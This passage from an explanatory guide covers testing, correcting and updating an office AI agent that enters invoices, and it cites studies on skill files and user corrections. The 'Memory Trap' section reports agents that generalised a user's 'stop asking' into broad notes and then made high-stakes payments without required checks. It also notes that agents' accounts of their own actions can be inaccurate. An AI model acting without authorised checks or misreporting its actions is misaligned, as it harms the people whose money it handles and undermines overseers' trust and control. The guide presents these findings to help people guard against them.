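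Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reply that their judge has little to interpret, since each requirement refers to a particular action or setting, and that it agreed closely with people, though they give no figure for the agreement. It would be better to have a program check many of these specific requirements directly. It could check whether the sound balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, for example, or check the amounts, dates and supplier names in the invoice test. A model is needed only to check free text, such as whether the agent's note to the accountants explains the problem, and a person can read whatever the model flags.

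Shi and colleagues did count the errors of their simulated customers. In 4 of 194 conversations, the customer made a mistake that could have caused even a perfect agent to fail. If every such mistake caused a failure, a perfect agent would pass all four attempts on only about 92% of tasks. This limit will start to matter as the best agents, which are now far below it, get closer.

People can test only the rules they know, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two other experts review each scenario to check that its requirements were shared expectations and not one author's preferences, but they acknowledge that the scenarios still reflect their own perspective. An office that forgot rule 2 when writing the procedure will probably forget it again when building the test, so the agent can pass even if it breaks that rule.

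Past invoices can reveal some of the missing rules. The tester can restore the test copy to its state at the start of an earlier month, including the open and closed months and each supplier's limit, and have the agent enter all 200 of that month's documents. The tester then compares the agent's entries with the clerk's, including the accountants' later corrections. If rule 2 is missing from the procedure, the comparison will show several invoices that the agent entered and the clerk sent to the department head. Somebody then has to ask the clerk about each difference. Some will be the agent's mistakes and a few will be hers, but a group of similar differences probably means that a rule is missing. The test won't reveal a rule for a case that didn't occur that month, so a month that includes the end of the financial year is a good choice.

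## Correcting the agent and keeping its instructions current

Suppose the agent has passed its tests and started on live invoices. In its second week, the clerk finds that it has entered an invoice without a purchase order number. She could add a line to the skill file, but that helps only if the file lacked the rule. If the file already had it as rule 2, the agent may not follow the new line either.

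### Finding the cause before changing the text

The same wrong entry can have several causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was missing | Nothing in the file covers the case | Add the rule |
| The agent didn't follow the rule | The file contains the rule, and the agent gets the document right when someone repeats the rule in the task instruction | Put the rule next to the step it affects, or have a program check the entry |
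| The agent read a rule too widely | The mistake resembles an earlier correction and disappears when someone removes that correction from the file | Add the missing condition and a case where the rule doesn't apply |
| The software changed | Documents that used to go through now fail, and the screen differs from the one in the recording | Update the step and leave the rules alone |
| A click missed its target | The agent chose the right action, but the screen shows a different result | Leave the text alone and check the screen after the action |

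Correcting an agent starts with checking what happened on the screen, because the agent's own account may describe what it meant to do. In *UI-Evol* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model does this by comparing the screenshots from before and after each action and writing down what changed. In one task, instructions from the web told the agent to select a whole document by dragging the mouse. The screenshots showed that it had selected only part of the text and then dragged that part to the end of the document, so the system rewrote the instruction to use Ctrl+A. The original instruction would have worked for a person, so rereading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

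Sometimes the screenshots show that the error came from how the agent operated the software rather than from its written instructions, so a rule about order numbers would not prevent it. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes how a misdirected click can submit the wrong form and how an outdated screenshot can lead an agent to repeat a transaction.

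If the agent clicked what it meant to click, the next step is to check whether the rule is in the file and whether the agent opened the file at all. *SkillClaw* (2026), which uses a model to revise skill files based on agents' work sessions, tells that model not to delete correct information just because an agent failed to use it. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), 16.0% of failed tasks passed after the instructions that agents had failed to follow were given more emphasis. The share of failures caused by unused rules could be higher, since emphasis doesn't always work, or lower, if some tasks would have passed on a second attempt anyway.

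Repeating a rule that is already in the instruction file does little to correct an agent. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that rules added to coding agents' skill files changed their behaviour mainly when they named a command or path that the old file didn't mention. By analogy, mentioning the department head's queue for the first time should help an office agent more than warning it about order numbers a third time.

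Checking the agent's work seems to help more. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would follow one person's earlier corrections, using 19 tasks from that person's past sessions with coding agents.

| What the models received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory program | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
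| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus a checker | 70.1% |

The last version changed both the wording and the checking, so its 16-point gain over supplying the relevant rules as text can't be credited to the checker alone. For the invoices, a program could reject any ordinary one with an empty order-number field, regardless of what the agent had read.

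### Working out what a correction means

The clerk returns a 12,400 invoice from Harlow Paper that has no order number and writes, "Send this invoice to the department head." Her reason is the missing order number, but as with a single recording, the agent could infer that the reason is the supplier or the amount. It could also apply the instruction to this invoice only.

Agents tend to save a user's correction as a broader rule than the user gave. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. A model judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the user's instruction.

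The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never acted without the necessary check. With them, Sonnet acted without it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 5%. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in an office.

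Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen. Let H be the cases to which the user's correction properly applies, and M the cases that the saved note covers. The note is too broad if

M \ H ≠ ∅

meaning that M contains cases outside H. If H is "invoices without an order number" and the note covers "invoices from Harlow Paper", every Harlow invoice that has an order number is such a case. The other possibility is that the note is accurate but the agent applies it beyond its stated limits. In one comparison, notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, against 86% for the broadest ones. Careful wording is therefore not enough, and the office also has to test what the agent does with the rule.

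Saving the original conversation instead of a note usually led to fewer unsafe actions. This advantage largely disappeared when the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed. Processing a folder of invoices is a similar task, so the same problem may arise there.

Four steps can narrow the correction down before it becomes a rule.

**Asking for the reason.** As in the earlier interviews, the clerk is asked what would have to be different for her to enter the invoice herself. She answers, "It would need an order number."

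The agent or a colleague can propose the rule in writing: "Send every invoice without an order number to the department head's queue, whatever the supplier or amount. Is that right?" The clerk can then object to a particular word.

**Test it on past cases.** The table compares three possible rules with what the clerk did.

| Past invoice | What the clerk did | "No order number" | "From Harlow Paper" | "Above 10,000" |
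|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Paper, 385, has an order number | Entered it | Enter | Send | Enter |
| Another supplier, 640, no order number | Sent it | Send | Enter | Enter |
| Another supplier, 14,000, has an order number | Entered it | Enter | Enter | Send |

Only the first rule gives the right result every time. The second invoice alone eliminates the other two, but the remaining invoices are useful because they eliminate another rule, one that sends an invoice for any of the three reasons.

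**Save it with its scope and date.** The entry could look like this:

```
RULE 2
Invoice without a purchase order number: don't enter it.
Send it to the department head's queue.
Applies to: invoices from all suppliers, whatever the amount.
Doesn't apply to: credit notes that name an invoice.
Reason: the department head must confirm who ordered the goods.
Source: clerk's correction of invoice HP-2291, 14 May.
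Owner: head of accounts payable. Next review: November.
```

If nobody can explain the correction, it is better to apply it only to that invoice and not save it as a rule. Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce system similarly leaves a rule inactive when its meaning is unclear.

A rule's scope matters even when the rule looks harmless. *AutoSkill* (2026), which creates skill files from a user's interactions with an agent, includes a text-rewriting file that says "Do not ask for clarification". That is reasonable for polishing a sentence, but an invoice agent that followed the same rule would guess when it should ask.

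### Gains on the corrected case and on new cases

After a correction, an agent may handle the same invoice properly just because the file now contains the answer. The studies that tested new cases are therefore the most useful to an office, as with recorded skills.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) is an early example, which inferred people's preferences from the changes they made to an agent's drafts. An edit, like a recording, doesn't show the person's reason. The method outperformed competing methods on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers left tests with real people for later.

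Two later studies, *UI-Evol* and *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), reran the tasks from which the agents had learned. In *EvoClawBench*, agents wrote skill files from their own first attempts. By contrast, *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept separate tasks for the final test, as did Zhou and colleagues.

| Study and model | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
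| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | The same tasks | Tasks completed | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, o3 | The same tasks | Tasks completed | 25.6% | 28.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | The same tasks | Average score | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The same tasks | Average score | 77.8% | 1.0% |
| Ni and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B | New tasks | Tasks completed | 48.3% | 69.8% |
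| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | New tasks | Answers that broke a preference | 100% | 39.2% |

#### Rerunning the same tasks

*UI-Evol* is the only one of these studies in which the agent worked through the screen. It used OSWorld's 369 tasks, so GPT-4o's gain amounts to about nine more completed tasks. Its success rate on operating-system tasks fell from 51.4% to 47.2%. Microsoft Research's web summary of *UI-Evol* reports that the agents also became more dependable. The evidence is that the overall success rate varied less across three runs. An office can't tell from a steady average which tasks it can hand over.

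The study also measured how often adequate instructions fail. People judged the web instructions sufficient in 45 of 50 sampled tasks, but the agent's success rate was only 41%. Even if all the successes were among those 45, it failed more than half of the tasks for which it had adequate instructions. (Microsoft's summary describes the instructions as "90% correct", which sounds as though each one contained a few errors.)

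A bad skill file probably didn't cause the collapse in *EvoClawBench*. After the first attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was supposed to write skill files for the second but created none. The same happened in the two other combinations of model and agent program whose scores fell to about 1% or less. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the declines to the quality and fit of the skills, but that can't explain a collapse without any skills, so something else in the procedure must have gone wrong.

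A small control experiment is another reason for caution. On four tasks, agents scored 4.1 points higher with a skill file they had written and 19.8 points higher with an empty one. Each condition ran only once, so chance may explain much of the difference. On 12 tasks, the whole skill-writing process raised the cost from $1.26 to $4.13 and slightly lowered the score.

#### Testing on new tasks

*Trace2Skill* provides the best evidence that lessons from past runs carry over to new tasks. An agent attempted 200 spreadsheet tasks, and the same model examined the results. For each failure, it could inspect the files, compare them with the correct answer and try a repair before proposing an edit to the skill file. The system then merged the proposals, favouring those that recurred across tasks, and tested the revised file on 200 other tasks. The score with the revised file was 69.8%, as shown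 in the table, compared with 48.3% with Anthropic's original spreadsheet skill and 27.7% without any skill.

The method also worked on documents such as forms, letters and invoices. After the larger model learned from 50 examples, its accuracy on 5,299 other questions about document images rose from 70.3% to 92.5%. These agents used commands and programs instead of a mouse. The correct answers were also available during learning, whereas an office has them only for entries that someone has checked.

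Merging many corrections also worked better than editing the file after each one. With the larger model, the agent completed 65.8% of the new spreadsheet tasks using the merged version, which took about three minutes to produce. It completed 61.8% using the version edited after every run, which took an hour. An office could therefore collect minor corrections for a week and look for patterns, but it should change the file immediately after a mistake that could send money to the wrong account.

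In TellOnce's tests, simulated users corrected the agents on one set of tasks, and the researchers then froze the rules and tested the agents on new tasks. On ClawArena, a benchmark of changing work situations, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in 39.2% of its answers with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best competing memory system, while its task score stayed about the same. When the model was given the selected rules as plain text, without checks, the figure was 55.5%. On travel planning, TellOnce's lead over the same competitor was three points for this model, which could be chance.

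#### When added guidance makes an agent worse

Several of these studies found that extra guidance can make agents perform worse. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill helped the larger model in *Trace2Skill* but lowered the smaller one's success rate from 19.0% to 9.7%. Revising the skill raised the smaller model's rate to 29.7%. On a different kind of table question, revisions based only on successful runs lowered the larger model's score from 74.7% to 64.3%. Ni and colleagues found that individual edits could repair some tasks while breaking others that had worked. In the travel-planning test, a competing system called Zoro reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's task score from 53.7% to 39.8%.

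So an office that changes its agent, or switches to a cheaper model, should test the existing skill file again with the new one.

### Keeping the file current

#### When the software changes

A software update may move the posting-date field, or it may require the approval e-mail before the amount. *MAGNET* (2026) distinguishes changes in appearance, like the first, from changes in workflow, like the second. The agent's instructions need a new description of the control after a change in appearance and a new order of steps after a change in workflow, but the closed-month rule stays the same in both cases.

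The agent may not produce an error when its instructions are out of date. *REBASE* (2026) tested saved procedures on new versions of nine apps and found that outdated steps failed silently. Comparing the old and new accessibility trees made most of the failing steps repairable. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) notes that outdated skills for software projects may also leave no error log to prompt a repair. It starts from the official list of changes in a release and tries to update only the affected guidance. The invoice office could similarly read the supplier's release notes and compare new screenshots with those from the clerk's recording.

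Automatic detection of changes works best for simple facts. The system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) found every changed web address and version number in one test, but only 60% to 67% of changes in settings and data formats. It detected two of three changes to login procedures and repaired none. A person should therefore go through the login and the first invoice after an update.

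The repair should also specify what stays the same. According to *Plover* (2026), a new prompt often describes what the user now wants but not which part of the workflow to keep. "In step 4, the posting date is now on the second tab; leave the other steps unchanged" is safer than "the form has changed".

#### When a policy changes

Suppose the company lowers the approval limit from 10,000 to 5,000 on 1 July. The accountants have to decide whether the new limit applies to invoices dated from 1 July or to all invoices entered from that day. Then someone has to replace the old limit everywhere, including in the test documents. An invoice for 6,000 now needs an approval e-mail, and the two test invoices with amounts on either side of 10,000 need new amounts on either side of 5,000.

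Old text accumulates if nobody removes it. *SkillOps* (2026) lists typical faults in a collection of skills, including duplicates, outdated copies, missing checks and skills that have become too narrow. It also lists remedies, such as repairing, merging and retiring skills. In the invoice file, two lines about approvals should be merged, and a special rule for a supplier the company no longer uses can be deleted.

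#### When people disagree

The clerk may tell the agent to enter credit notes that have no order number, while the department head wants to see them first. If the agent follows whoever corrected it last, it may handle the same kind of credit note differently from one week to the next. TellOnce can revise a user's rules when that user gives new feedback, but it was tested with a separate memory for each simulated user, so the tests don't show how it would handle two people who want different things.

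Each rule therefore needs an owner who can settle such disputes. The accountants could own the rules on dates and credit notes, the head of accounts payable could own those on approvals and order numbers, and the software's administrator could own the one on supplier holds. Anyone can propose a change to a rule, but its owner must approve it. The agent should have read-only access to the file so it can't turn a remark into a rule by itself.

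#### After every edit

Adding a line to an agent's instructions can change how it handles documents that the line doesn't mention. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found a severe form of this in models that had learned skills through training. Repairs that helped the skills work together largely erased the skill being edited. A text file doesn't lose its old lines this way, so the result is only a warning. The paper suggests keeping versions and rerunning old tests, which suits text files too.

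For the invoices, this means saving the previous version of the instructions, adding the corrected document to the test set and rerunning all the old test documents. One run can miss a new fault. If an edit makes the agent get a document wrong 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing the fault, while five runs have a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

The test also needs a document that nobody used when writing the repair. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) illustrates this with a skill for building software connections. Failures on two tasks led to a revision, and the revised skill then passed a third task that had shown the same faults under the old version. For rule 2, the equivalent would be an invoice that has no order number and comes from a supplier not in any of the examples.

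There seems to be no reliable published report that tracks such corrections in a real office for several months and gives error rates before and after. The hour a month for upkeep in the earlier calculation is therefore a guess, and an office has to measure its own upkeep time. A simple log of the date, the document, the cause of the mistake, the rule that changed and the minutes spent would be enough. If the agent fails to follow the same rule a third time, the office should stop rewording the rule and have a program enforce it.
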